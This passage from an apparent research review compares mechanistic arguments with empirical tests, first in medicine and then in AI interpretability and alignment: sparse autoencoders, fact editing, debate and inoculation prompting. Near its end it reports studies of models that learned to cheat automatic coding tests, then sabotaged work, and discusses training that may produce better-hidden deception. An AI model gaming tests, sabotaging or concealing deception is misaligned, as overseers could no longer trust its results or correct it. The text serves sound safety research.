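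Even when the mechanisms are well established, their overall effect may be unknown. Some blood pressure drugs increase the amount of ACE-2, a protein that the COVID-19 virus uses to enter cells but that also protects the lungs. The drugs could therefore make the disease worse, milder, or both at different stages. Aronson and colleagues accept that researchers need to compare patients to find out which effect is larger. A strong mechanistic argument is often more useful for rejecting a weak positive result than for predicting an overall effect. *The failure of drug repurposing for COVID-19* suggests that an apparent benefit is probably spurious if the trial evidence is weak and there is strong evidence against a mechanism.

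### Carrying a trial result to a new population

Mechanistic reasoning can also be used to judge whether a trial result applies to people unlike those in the trial, which philosophers call extrapolation. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, note that trials sometimes exclude up to 90% of potentially eligible patients. The drug benoxaprofen worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65, but it killed a significant number of elderly patients once doctors began to prescribe it. Doctors should have suspected a problem, because the liver breaks the drug down and frail elderly people have weaker liver function.

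*Mechanisms Matter* observes that even the firmest supporters of EBM accept the use of mechanisms in judging external validity. For instance, if a trial excluded everyone over 60, its result probably applies to a 61-year-old, whose body works much like a 60-year-old's, but it may not apply to a 90-year-old. Howick and colleagues nevertheless raise four objections to relying on such reasoning.

Knowledge of mechanisms is often incomplete, so two populations may share every mechanism that researchers know about and still differ in one that they have missed. IARC's assessments of DEHP, a chemical that causes liver tumours in rats and mice, are an example. Williamson recounts that the agency lowered its estimate of the risk to humans in 2000 because the mechanism in rodents seemed irrelevant to people. It raised the estimate again in 2011, after researchers had found further mechanisms, some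 of which were relevant.

The next objection is that studies of mechanisms have their own problems with external validity. Researchers usually discover mechanisms in controlled laboratory experiments, which exclude influences present in ordinary life. For example, the herbal remedy St John's wort increases the activity of enzymes that break down many drugs and steroids in the laboratory, but a clinical study suggested that it did not lower people's levels of certain steroids, perhaps because the body compensated.

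Mechanisms can also behave paradoxically, so a drug may have opposite effects in two populations that share the same mechanism. Williamson replies that doctors need to understand mechanisms to explain such reversals and improve treatment, but he agrees that they need clinical studies to discover the reversals.

The fourth objection is what the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. To apply a result from rats to humans, researchers must know that the two species are alike in the relevant ways. But if they knew enough about the human mechanism to be sure of that, they could predict the effect in humans without the rats. Steel avoids the circle by comparing only the stages of the mechanism where the species are likely to differ. His example is aflatoxin, a poison that causes far more cancer in rats than in mice. Rats, mice and humans begin to process it in a similar way.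 At the next stage mice detoxify it very effectively, while rats and humans do not, so the rat is the better guide to humans.

Howick and colleagues answer that Steel needed human studies to make this comparison, which made the rat studies redundant. But they also complain that one of the human studies used blood samples and did not measure clinical outcomes. The second complaint undermines the first, because if the human evidence covers only how the poison is processed, researchers still need the rats to learn that poison processed in this way leads to cancer. Williamson gives the similar example of benzo[a]pyrene. IARC had no human studies that measured both exposure and cancer, but it judged the chemical carcinogenic in humans because the animal evidence was excellent and the human mechanism was similar. Researchers can therefore avoid the circle if they can establish the similarity without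 already knowing the outcome.

It is usually easier to show that a result won't carry over than to show that it will. Pérez-González and Rocca (2022), in *Evidence of biological mechanisms and health predictions*, point out that one relevant difference can be enough to make a doctor doubt that a treatment will work. For example, some patients develop antibodies against botulinum toxin, and a doctor who finds them can expect the treatment to work less well without understanding everything else about the patient. Harm, by contrast, is easier to predict than to rule out. One harmful mechanism is enough to call a treatment unsafe, but to call it safe a doctor has to rule out every harmful mechanism, including undiscovered ones.

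### The criteria applied to the deception direction

The laboratory in the invented example concluded that its chatbot would be honest because training had reduced a deception probe's score to zero. Researchers can collect much of the evidence that Aronson and colleagues ask for, often more easily than biologists can. They can add the probe's direction to the model's activations or remove it, vary the strength, try other ways of changing the same behaviour, and repeat the work on several models. If the model deceived more when they added the direction and less when they removed it, they would have good evidence that the direction influences deception.

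That would still fall short of Howick's first criterion. Boxo and colleagues found that a model can encode deception in many directions, and there may be other mechanisms that a linear probe cannot find. The laboratory has studied one direction and has no way to show that it has found them all. It also does not know how the mechanism behaves under the intervention it uses, which is training with a penalty. The experiments above leave the weights as they are, but training changes them and may change how the model produces deception. Doctors know that radiotherapy shrinks a goitre without altering the mechanics of breathing, but the laboratory does not know which parts of the model will stay the same during training.

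The second criterion is easier to meet. The laboratory can repeat the training with different random seeds, report how much the results vary, and state that the penalty could produce either honesty or better-hidden deception. But once it acknowledges both possibilities, its conclusion no longer follows, because it cannot predict from the mechanism alone which one it will get. Cundy and Gleave found both outcomes in their experiments with a lie detector.

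The claim that the chatbot will be honest is also a safety claim, so the asymmetry that Pérez-González and Rocca describe makes it harder to support than to reject. If researchers found a second direction that still made the trained model deceive, they would have good reason to reject the claim, but failing to find one would be much weaker evidence for it.

Some chains of reasoning about neural networks have no gaps at all. If researchers delete the component of an activation along $w$, the remaining activation $\tilde{h}$ has no component in that direction:

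$$w \cdot \tilde{h} = w \cdot h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\,\|w\|^2 = 0$$

This holds for every input and every model, so nobody needs an experiment to confirm it. But it concerns one direction in the activations, and researchers do not yet know how to infer honest behaviour from it without a test.

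## What happened when sparse autoencoders were tested against simpler tools?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) split a model's activations into features that people can try to name. Their supporters had a plausible mechanistic argument that a classifier built from these features would work better on unfamiliar prompts than an ordinary linear probe. Since the start of 2025, several groups have compared SAEs with simpler tools on this and other tasks, and the simpler tools have usually done at least as well.

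### The training objective, and what researchers hoped for

An SAE has two parts. An encoder computes the feature strengths $z$ from an activation $h$, and a decoder uses them to reconstruct $h$:

$$z = \sigma(Wh + c), \qquad \hat{h} = Dz + b$$

The function $\sigma$ sets weak entries of $z$ to zero. Training adjusts $W$, $c$, $D$ and $b$ to minimise the average, over many activations, of

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z)$$

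Here $\Omega(z)$ is the penalty for using many features. The standard penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the entries, also shrinks the entries that stay above zero, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues note in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of 138 studies. Some later designs count the non-zero entries instead, or keep a fixed number of the largest ones. Most of the tests below used Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models. These SAEs have about 16,000 to a million features, and their penalty counts non-zero entries.

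The loss doesn't involve human concepts, so researchers have to name the features afterwards, usually by asking another language model to describe the texts that activate each one.

An ordinary linear probe is "dense", meaning that it has a weight for every dimension of the activation, so it can use any pattern that separates its training examples, including accidental ones. If all the harmful prompts in the training data happen to be commands and some of the harmless ones are questions, the probe may partly learn to detect question marks. Researchers hoped that SAE-based classifiers would reduce this problem. If an SAE had already isolated concepts such as danger and violence in single features, a probe that could use only a few features would have to rely on the most important concepts and would have little room to learn accidental patterns.

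This argument assumes that the property of interest is a simple combination of a few concepts, that the SAE has learned those concepts cleanly, and that the probe picks them over features that represent the accidental patterns.

### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who had put a lot of work into SAEs, tested the argument. They reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with problems like detecting deception, they should already be useful for something. They tried using SAEs to recognise prompts in which the user wants to do harm, partly because they thought SAEs might have an advantage there.

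The team used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, which has 9 billion weights. They had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples. The out-of-distribution examples came from different datasets and included jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) absent from the training data, as well as harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous-sounding text.

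The dense probe was almost perfect, with an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation examples and about 0.999 out of distribution. Probes that used a single SAE feature were much worse and could not fit even the training data. With roughly 20 features, the SAE probes fitted the training data and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution prompts, where SAEs should have done best according to the mechanistic argument.

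The SAEs may have underperformed because they were trained on activations from ordinary text and not from the model's own conversations. The researchers therefore trained them further on chat data, which closed only about half the gap to the dense probe. Training new SAEs from scratch on chat data gave similar results.

The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs in another way. In an early version of the data, only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team noticed this because one of the best SAE features for the task seemed to respond to question marks, and they removed such formatting differences before the final comparison. The dense probe might otherwise have learned these differences and generalised worse.

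The dense probe's AUC of 0.999 also left almost no room for improvement, so an SAE probe could not have beaten it by a useful margin. The result is good evidence that SAEs were unnecessary for this task and that their features captured harmful intent poorly, but it is weaker evidence about tasks where dense probes perform poorly.

It is also unclear which assumption failed. In CAST, everyone in the comparison had already responded to the drug, so the investigators knew that it suppressed extra heartbeats and that the mistake was in a later step of the argument. The DeepMind researchers could not narrow it down this way. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The SAE may have missed some of the right concepts or learned them badly, or it may have represented accidental patterns just as well as meaningful ones. The researchers guessed that several of these explanations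 were true. This result and similar findings elsewhere led them to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

### More datasets and stronger baselines

SAEs might have helped more on harder tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions about texts. Some questions are simple, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball, and others are difficult, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. The researchers ran their main experiments on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core ones on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

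Trying many SAE probes and reporting the one with the best test score will make SAEs look better than they are. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who tries several methods, picks the one that does best on validation data, and only then looks at the test data. They ran this procedure once with five standard classifiers and once with SAE probes added. Under ordinary conditions, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance was slightly lower than with the standard classifiers alone.

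They then made the tasks harder in four ways:

- they limited the training data, to as few as 2 examples
- they made one answer much rarer than the other, down to 5% of the examples
- they flipped up to half of the training labels at random
- on eight datasets they changed the kind of text between training and testing, for example by translating it.

In the last two conditions, validation results predict test results poorly, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, a standard way to fit a dense linear probe. SAEs did not improve results on average in any of the four conditions.

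One task was to detect whether a sentence mentioned a living room, and a single SAE feature did this with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64. The feature was also less active on the words for "living room" in each of 15 other languages than on the English phrase. It tracked the English expression rather than the concept the task required, but a person reading its most active examples would have labelled it "living rooms", and every example would have fitted that label.

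In 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found a small advantage for SAE probes on a biology dataset. Their probes used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had so far used only the last position. With last-position probes, SAEs beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When Kantamneni and colleagues tested Bricken's approach on 60 datasets, the figure rose to 19.6%, but the baseline still used only one position. They then gave the baseline an equivalent improvement, a probe that learns which positions to attend to, and the SAEs' share of wins fell to 8.7%. More than half of the apparent gain came from comparing an improved method with an unimproved baseline.

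Gallifant and colleagues reported in 2025 that SAE-based classifiers beat baselines on safety-related datasets, but those baselines also used a single position. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that using a single position may not explain the whole disagreement, because the studies also differed in their data, feature selection and classifiers.

The main finding has held up on a smaller set of tasks. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) repeated the comparison on eight text-classification datasets, and probes on SAE features and on raw activations both scored 92.21. A related method, which computes the best sparse combination for each input instead of relying on a trained encoder, ranked above both. The idea of describing activations with a few features may therefore be sounder than the usual way of doing it. But the test used familiar data, so it doesn't show whether the related method would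 generalise better.

### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

Probing only tests whether a feature indicates that something is present. Researchers had also hoped to make a model express a concept by steering it with the matching feature's direction. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both uses on 500 concepts and two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights. The concepts came from the published labels of Gemma Scope features, so each one had a feature that supposedly represented it.

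For detection, each method had to tell texts that contained the concept from texts that did not, including some that used a related word in a different sense. For steering, the model had to answer an ordinary instruction while working the concept in. Another language model then gave the answer 0, 1 or 2 points for how well it included the concept ($c$), how well it followed the instruction ($i$) and how fluent it was ($f$). The overall score was the harmonic mean,

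$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

which counts as zero if any of the three is zero. This prevents a method from scoring well by making the model repeat the concept and ignore the question.

The table gives averages over both models and two layers in each. Difference of means subtracts one average activation from another to get its direction. LoRA is a form of further training that takes little compute and adds a small number of weights.

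| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE, feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |

Much of the failure in detection was due to the features' published labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and used 144 examples per concept to find the best feature, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. So the SAE often had a useful feature, but the labels did not reliably identify it. Even the best feature was only about as good as a classifier that counts words and uses nothing from inside the model. The word-counting classifier may have benefited from the artificial data, since a language model wrote the positive examples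 and may have left recognisable patterns in them.

Choosing features that were better at detection did not improve the steering score, which went from 0.165 to 0.157. The linear probe was one of the best detectors, but it was worse than the SAE at steering. A direction that detects a concept evidently does not always control it. This is a further problem for the honesty penalty in the invented example, because its direction came from a probe.

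Asking the model to include the concept worked far better than any form of steering, and its lead was larger on the larger model. Prompting scored about 0.7 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one, while the SAE scored below 0.2 on both. Prompting has an unusual advantage here because developers train chat models to follow instructions. It would be a less obvious baseline for a safety use in which the model might not cooperate, such as steering to stop a model from recognising that it is being tested.

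Later work has made SAEs more competitive with simpler tools for steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) argues that researchers had been choosing features by the inputs that activate them, which is a poor guide to how the features affect the output. Choosing features by their effect on the output closed most of the gap with the simple baselines. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled features of the larger Gemma model by matching them with the tags that users give to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. The resulting features steered about as well as LoRA on several of the sites, but less well than prompting overall.

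The comparison with LoRA is less favourable to SAEs than it looks. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, then compared their results with the LoRA score that Wu and colleagues had obtained on different concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts than on the old ones, possibly because the tags are simpler, so LoRA might have scored higher on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen's method also needs labelled data, and one of the main attractions of SAEs was that they did not need labels.

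The best way to choose features is still unsettled. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing features by the usual statistical scores does not yield the most effective ones. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss another benchmark, which tested control over the language in which a model answers. A difference of means on the raw activations scored 84.5, compared with 42.3 for the SAE version. The two methods worked at different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

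### Why reconstruction error was a poor guide

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE against, so researchers judged new SAEs largely by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. This accuracy was easy to measure and improve, but it was a surrogate outcome, like the count of extra heartbeats in CAST.

A simple case shows how an SAE can reconstruct activations well and still lose something important. Suppose a concept contributes $s\,u$ to an activation, where $s$ is the concept's strength and $u$ is a direction of length 1, at right angles to everything else in the activation. If the SAE represents the concept, the squared error falls by $s^2$. The SAE also has to use one more feature, which costs $\lambda$ if the penalty counts non-zero entries. Representing the concept therefore reduces the loss only if

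$$s^2 > \lambda.$$

A faint concept fails this condition even if the model's behaviour depends on it. A linear probe can still detect the concept by giving $u$ a large weight, if there is little noise in that direction. Rare concepts are at a similar disadvantage. Because the loss is averaged over the training text and the number of features is limited, a feature for a common phrase may reduce the loss more than a feature for an unusual kind of request.

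The harmful-intent experiment provides direct evidence of such losses. The DeepMind researchers trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This lowered the AUC by only 0.002 on familiar prompts, but by 0.048 on out-of-distribution prompts. Someone who tested only familiar prompts would have concluded that the reconstructions lost nothing important.

Averages can also hide losses at particular words. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), which examines SAEs as a way to stop models from revealing personal data, measured reconstruction error separately at the positions where such data occur. In the deeper layers, the errors at those positions were higher, and the paper warns that good reconstruction over a whole corpus does not guarantee good reconstruction at the positions a researcher wants to change.

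Better reconstruction has also brought little improvement on other tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found only a slight, statistically insignificant upward trend in probing performance. The design in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reconstructs activations more accurately than the SAE it started from, but the accuracy of probes on its features rose only from 93.69% to 93.71%. According to *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), trained SAEs reconstructed activations significantly better than partly random ones in all 30 comparisons, but gave significantly better single-feature probes in only 21.

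Letting an SAE use more features per input makes accurate reconstruction easier, but it can also make the SAE much worse at finding the right features. Lamsiyah and colleagues report an experiment on artificial data, which researchers generated from 128 known features. An SAE that could use 20 features per input recovered 98.4% of these true features, whereas one that could use 50 recovered 23.4%.

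Changing the SAE training objective may help, but it has not done so reliably. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested a new objective on one small model, using SAEs matched for reconstruction and sparsity. On 113 labelled tasks, probes with five features scored about 0.004 lower in AUC under the new objective.

### Were these the right tasks?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected to the harmful-intent experiment when its results appeared. He thought that even a perfect SAE, with clear features and nothing missing, might not produce probes that generalise much better than dense ones. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which is a claim about classifiers, not SAEs. He had never found the arguments for it very strong.

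Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that SAEs should be useful for tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been content if SAEs had come close, but the size of the gap suggested to him that they had failed to find the right concepts. He said this experiment was only one factor in his overall view, which rested on several failed applications and other known defects of SAEs.

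Marks is probably right that the experiment is weaker evidence about the quality of SAE features than it seems. But this does not support the original mechanistic argument. Researchers who knew SAEs very well had found that argument convincing enough to build a project on, and they noticed its weak step only when the result went against SAEs. After the test, they were no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should have won.

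Marks thinks a fairer test would have people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones a classifier may rely on. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar on three tasks, but used a language model to label the features as relevant or irrelevant. Removing the irrelevant ones raised the out-of-distribution AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. These gains were much smaller than the losses the change of data had caused.

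Marks also sees a use for SAEs when researchers know about a misleading pattern but lack the data to train it away. In earlier work, he and his colleagues had a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. They removed the gender-related features without needing data in which gender and profession were uncorrelated. Later work found that deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought, but still expects the approach to be useful where no such shortcut exists.

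### What SAEs have found

SAEs have been most successful at finding things researchers were not looking for. The question-mark feature in the DeepMind data is an example, and the team doubted that they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone. Because the problem is in the data, an SAE for any suitable model may reveal it, not just one for the model under study.

Kantamneni and colleagues made two similar discoveries. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, one of the best features responded mainly to punctuation, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts more often ended in a space. In CoLA, a collection of sentences that experts had marked as grammatical or ungrammatical, one feature often conflicted with the official labels, and many of the disputed sentences really were ungrammatical. The researchers asked three language models to judge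 1,000 CoLA sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the official label for 25% of them.

In both cases they later reached the same conclusion with logistic regression. For the punctuation problem, they ran the ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of other text and looked at where it responded most strongly. So neither discovery required SAEs, although the SAE results came first, and a problem is easier to find when researchers already know what to look for. The SAE feature still did better on the CoLA sentences with wrong labels. It matched the language models' classifications considerably more often than the ordinary probe did, presumably because the probe had learned from the wrong labels.

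SAEs did beat the baselines on at least one practical task. Karvonen and colleagues wanted to stop a model from using regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, when it wrote code. They had few labelled examples, and switching off SAE features worked better than the alternatives. The DeepMind researchers consider this a somewhat niche case, because "is a regular expression" is a simple concept that an SAE can easily capture.

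By late 2026 the practical advice was fairly specific. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe when the property to detect is already known. To control a model, they recommend trying simple directions in the raw activations before using an SAE. They see a stronger case for SAEs when researchers want a reusable set of features for exploring many questions. This advice rests mostly on tests of models with 9 billion weights or fewer, and far fewer controlled comparisons exist for exploration than for probing. One participant in the discussion with Marks noted that it was still unclear whether SAEs suggest better hypotheses about a model than cheaper methods do, including methods that only examine its outputs.

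## How have other well-motivated alignment methods fared in tests?

SAE-based classifiers usually performed worse than simpler tools, but other alignment methods with equally plausible arguments have had more varied results. These include editing facts inside models, searching for a model's beliefs without labelled examples, having models debate each other, and training models on bad behaviour while explicitly asking for it.

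### Editing a fact where the model stores it

If developers knew where a model stores a piece of knowledge, it would seem natural to change it there. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) tried this on simple facts, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. This early work used models that are small by current standards, with 1.5 and 6 billion weights.

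Their method for finding facts, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

1. The model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers record its activations.
2. They add random noise to the words "The Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. They repeat the noisy run but restore one of the recorded activations.

If restoring an activation makes "Seattle" much more likely again, that activation probably carries the fact. Across 1,000 facts, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one activation in a middle layer, at the end of the subject's name, recovered up to 8.7 points. Most of this effect came through the MLP modules, the parts of each layer that process each position in the text separately. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLP modules store facts about the subject.

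Their editing method, ROME, treats a weight matrix $W$ in one of these modules as a memory that returns a value when it receives a key. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they compute a key $k_*$ for the Space Needle and find a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". They then replace $W$ with

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*},$$

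where $C$ describes how keys vary in ordinary text and helps keep the other memories intact. Multiplying out gives $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$, so the algebra guarantees that the matrix returns the new value. It does not guarantee that the model will use the new fact when someone rephrases the question, or that it will leave other landmarks in Seattle.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME and several baselines on 7,500 false statements. ROME scored 89.2 out of 100 on a combined measure of success, generalisation and specificity, while the best baseline, a constrained form of further training, scored 66.9. Edits also worked best, on average, in roughly the layers that causal tracing had identified. The researchers took this as confirmation that they understood where the model stores facts.

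Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared individual facts instead of averages. If facts are best edited where the model stores them, editing a layer should work better for the facts that tracing finds there. They checked 652 facts in the larger model and found no such pattern. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

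One reason for caution is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation between facts for tracing to explain. But they got similar results with other editing methods, other measures of success and a second model. They also changed the editing task to make it more like causal tracing. Even in the most favourable version, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation.

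The mistake was to infer where an edit works best from where information passes through the model. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers have contributed. Causal tracing was still somewhat useful because it drew attention to the end of the subject's name, where edits do work better on average. ROME therefore edits models successfully, even though its original justification was partly wrong.

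Later researchers have used ROME without the tracing step. *CounterMoral* (2026), for example, used it to edit moral judgements at a preset layer. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* describes a case where editing seemed to give strong evidence for a location that turned out to be wrong. ROME's test of success was also narrow. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Cohen, Biran and colleagues checked whether editing a fact also updated the model's answers about other facts that follow from it. The editing methods often failed at this, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked best.

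### Finding a model's beliefs without labels

A model may say something false even though its activations contain the right answer. A linear probe could recover that answer, but researchers can only train one on questions they can label, and they most want to use it on questions they can't answer themselves. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed using logical consistency instead of labels. A statement and its negation cannot both be true, so they searched the activations for a direction that does not classify both as true.

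For each question they built two versions of the text, $x^+$ ending in "yes" and $x^-$ ending in "no". They then trained a probe $p$, which outputs a probability, to minimise

$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. On average over six models and ten datasets, the method was about 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly.

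The argument assumes that few properties other than truth behave in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that many do. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a banana, and let $h$ be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it does not. A probe with $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$ has a loss of

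$$\big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 + \min\{h,\, 1-h\}^2 = 0.$$

That is the lowest possible loss, even though the probe's output carries no information about the truth. The proof does not show which property a probe will find in practice, so they also ran experiments. When they added either "banana" or "shed" at random to the prompts, probes often learned to detect the word. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, probes could learn to detect her opinion instead of the right answer.

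The original test used datasets in which truth was probably one of the most prominent differences between the texts, so it could not expose this problem. Later methods have reduced the problem but not removed it. The method in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) is better at ignoring distracting features, but cannot separate a model's own knowledge from the knowledge it attributes to a character. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Wen, Ankner and colleagues searched for labels that the model can easily predict from one another. Training on these labels worked as well as training on correct labels for three tasks, but the method fails for concepts that are not already prominent in the model.

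### Debate between AI systems

People may be unable to check the work of an AI system that is more capable than they are. In *AI Safety via Debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two systems argue for opposing answers while a person judges, in the hope that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute.

They supported this with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Suppose the judge can only do quick checks. With one adviser, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there an $x$ that passes this check?", because the adviser can produce the $x$. This class of problems is called NP. With two debaters, the judge can settle questions of the form

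$$\exists x_1\, \forall x_2\, \exists x_3 \ldots\ \varphi(x_1, \ldots, x_n),$$

where one debater chooses $x_1$, the opponent replies with $x_2$, and so on. The judge only checks whether the final sequence satisfies $\varphi$. If both sides play perfectly, the winner of that single sequence reveals the answer to the whole question, even though the judge could never examine every possible sequence. Such questions cover the class PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is much larger than NP.

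The theorem is sound, but it applies to people and AI systems only if the debaters play perfectly and the judge makes no mistakes in the final check. A dishonest debater could also give an argument so long and complicated that an honest opponent knows it is wrong but cannot find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes a form of debate that avoids this problem, but the proof needs extra assumptions about how stable the arguments are.

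In early experiments in 2022, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave people hard questions about long passages, together with written arguments for a right and a wrong answer. The arguments did not make people more accurate, and neither did a second round of counterarguments. Khan, Hughes and colleagues had much better results in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Their judges could not read the passage, but the debating models could read it and support their claims with verified quotations. Accuracy rose from 60% without a debate to 88% with one for human judges, and from 48% to 76% for AI judges.

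Much of that gain could come from the judge receiving information about a hidden passage. A better baseline is consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested human debaters and found that judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested a wider range of tasks with AI judges. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had information the judge lacked, but results were mixed on the other tasks.

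More recent evidence is also favourable. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) found that people judging claims about COVID-19 were about 10 percentage points more accurate with AI debate than with a single AI adviser.

Debate therefore helps people use information they cannot see for themselves. There is less evidence that debate lets judges settle problems too hard for them to work out, as the complexity argument predicts. The experiments do not refute that argument, because it assumes perfect play and none of the debaters played perfectly. Khan and colleagues did find that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, as the argument would predict.

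### Asking for the behaviour one wants to prevent

Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated areas. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of selected questions unrelated to code. This effect disappeared when the training prompts asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

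Inoculation prompting turns that observation into a method. Developers who expect their training data to contain bad behaviour add an instruction asking for it, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. This looks counterproductive, because it rewards the model for obeying a request to misbehave. The argument in its favour is that a model adjusts less to examples it already expects. Training typically minimises $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the next token in the example. The slope of this loss with respect to the token's score is

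$$p - 1,$$

which approaches zero as $p$ approaches 1. If the instruction already makes the behaviour likely, there is less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues tested this in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). In one experiment, all the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters, and the added instruction said that the model always speaks Spanish. Tested without the instruction, the trained model still answered in capitals, but in English. The method also reduced emergent misalignment. A 2025 paper by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues found that instructions worked better if they produced more of the bad behaviour before training. This supports the proposed mechanism, in which the instruction works by making the examples less surprising.

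In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Anthropic researchers tested inoculation on a problem closer to real development (MacDiarmid, Wright et al., 2025). They trained a model on coding tasks, where it learned to cheat the automatic tests. The cheating led to other misaligned behaviour, such as sabotage. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced this other misalignment by 75 to 90%, though the model still cheated in more than 99% of cases.

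Rewarding a model for behaving badly when asked to could plausibly make it more willing to misbehave, but could also plausibly confine the behaviour to those requests. Tests showed which effect was larger in these cases, which would have been hard to predict from the two mechanistic arguments alone.

### Persona features

One of the better results for SAEs also comes from research on emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used an SAE to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after harmful training. Several features had become more active. The most important one, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, responded to quotations from morally questionable characters.

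Adding this feature's direction to the original model's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from a misaligned model's activations reduced the misalignment. The feature's activity also helped predict which trained models would be misaligned. These results are good evidence that the feature influences misalignment, and the researchers found the feature without knowing in advance what to look for.

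Further training on a few hundred harmless examples was a simpler way to repair the model. It restored alignment and didn't require looking at the features. The internal evidence helped more with explaining and predicting the problem than with fixing it.

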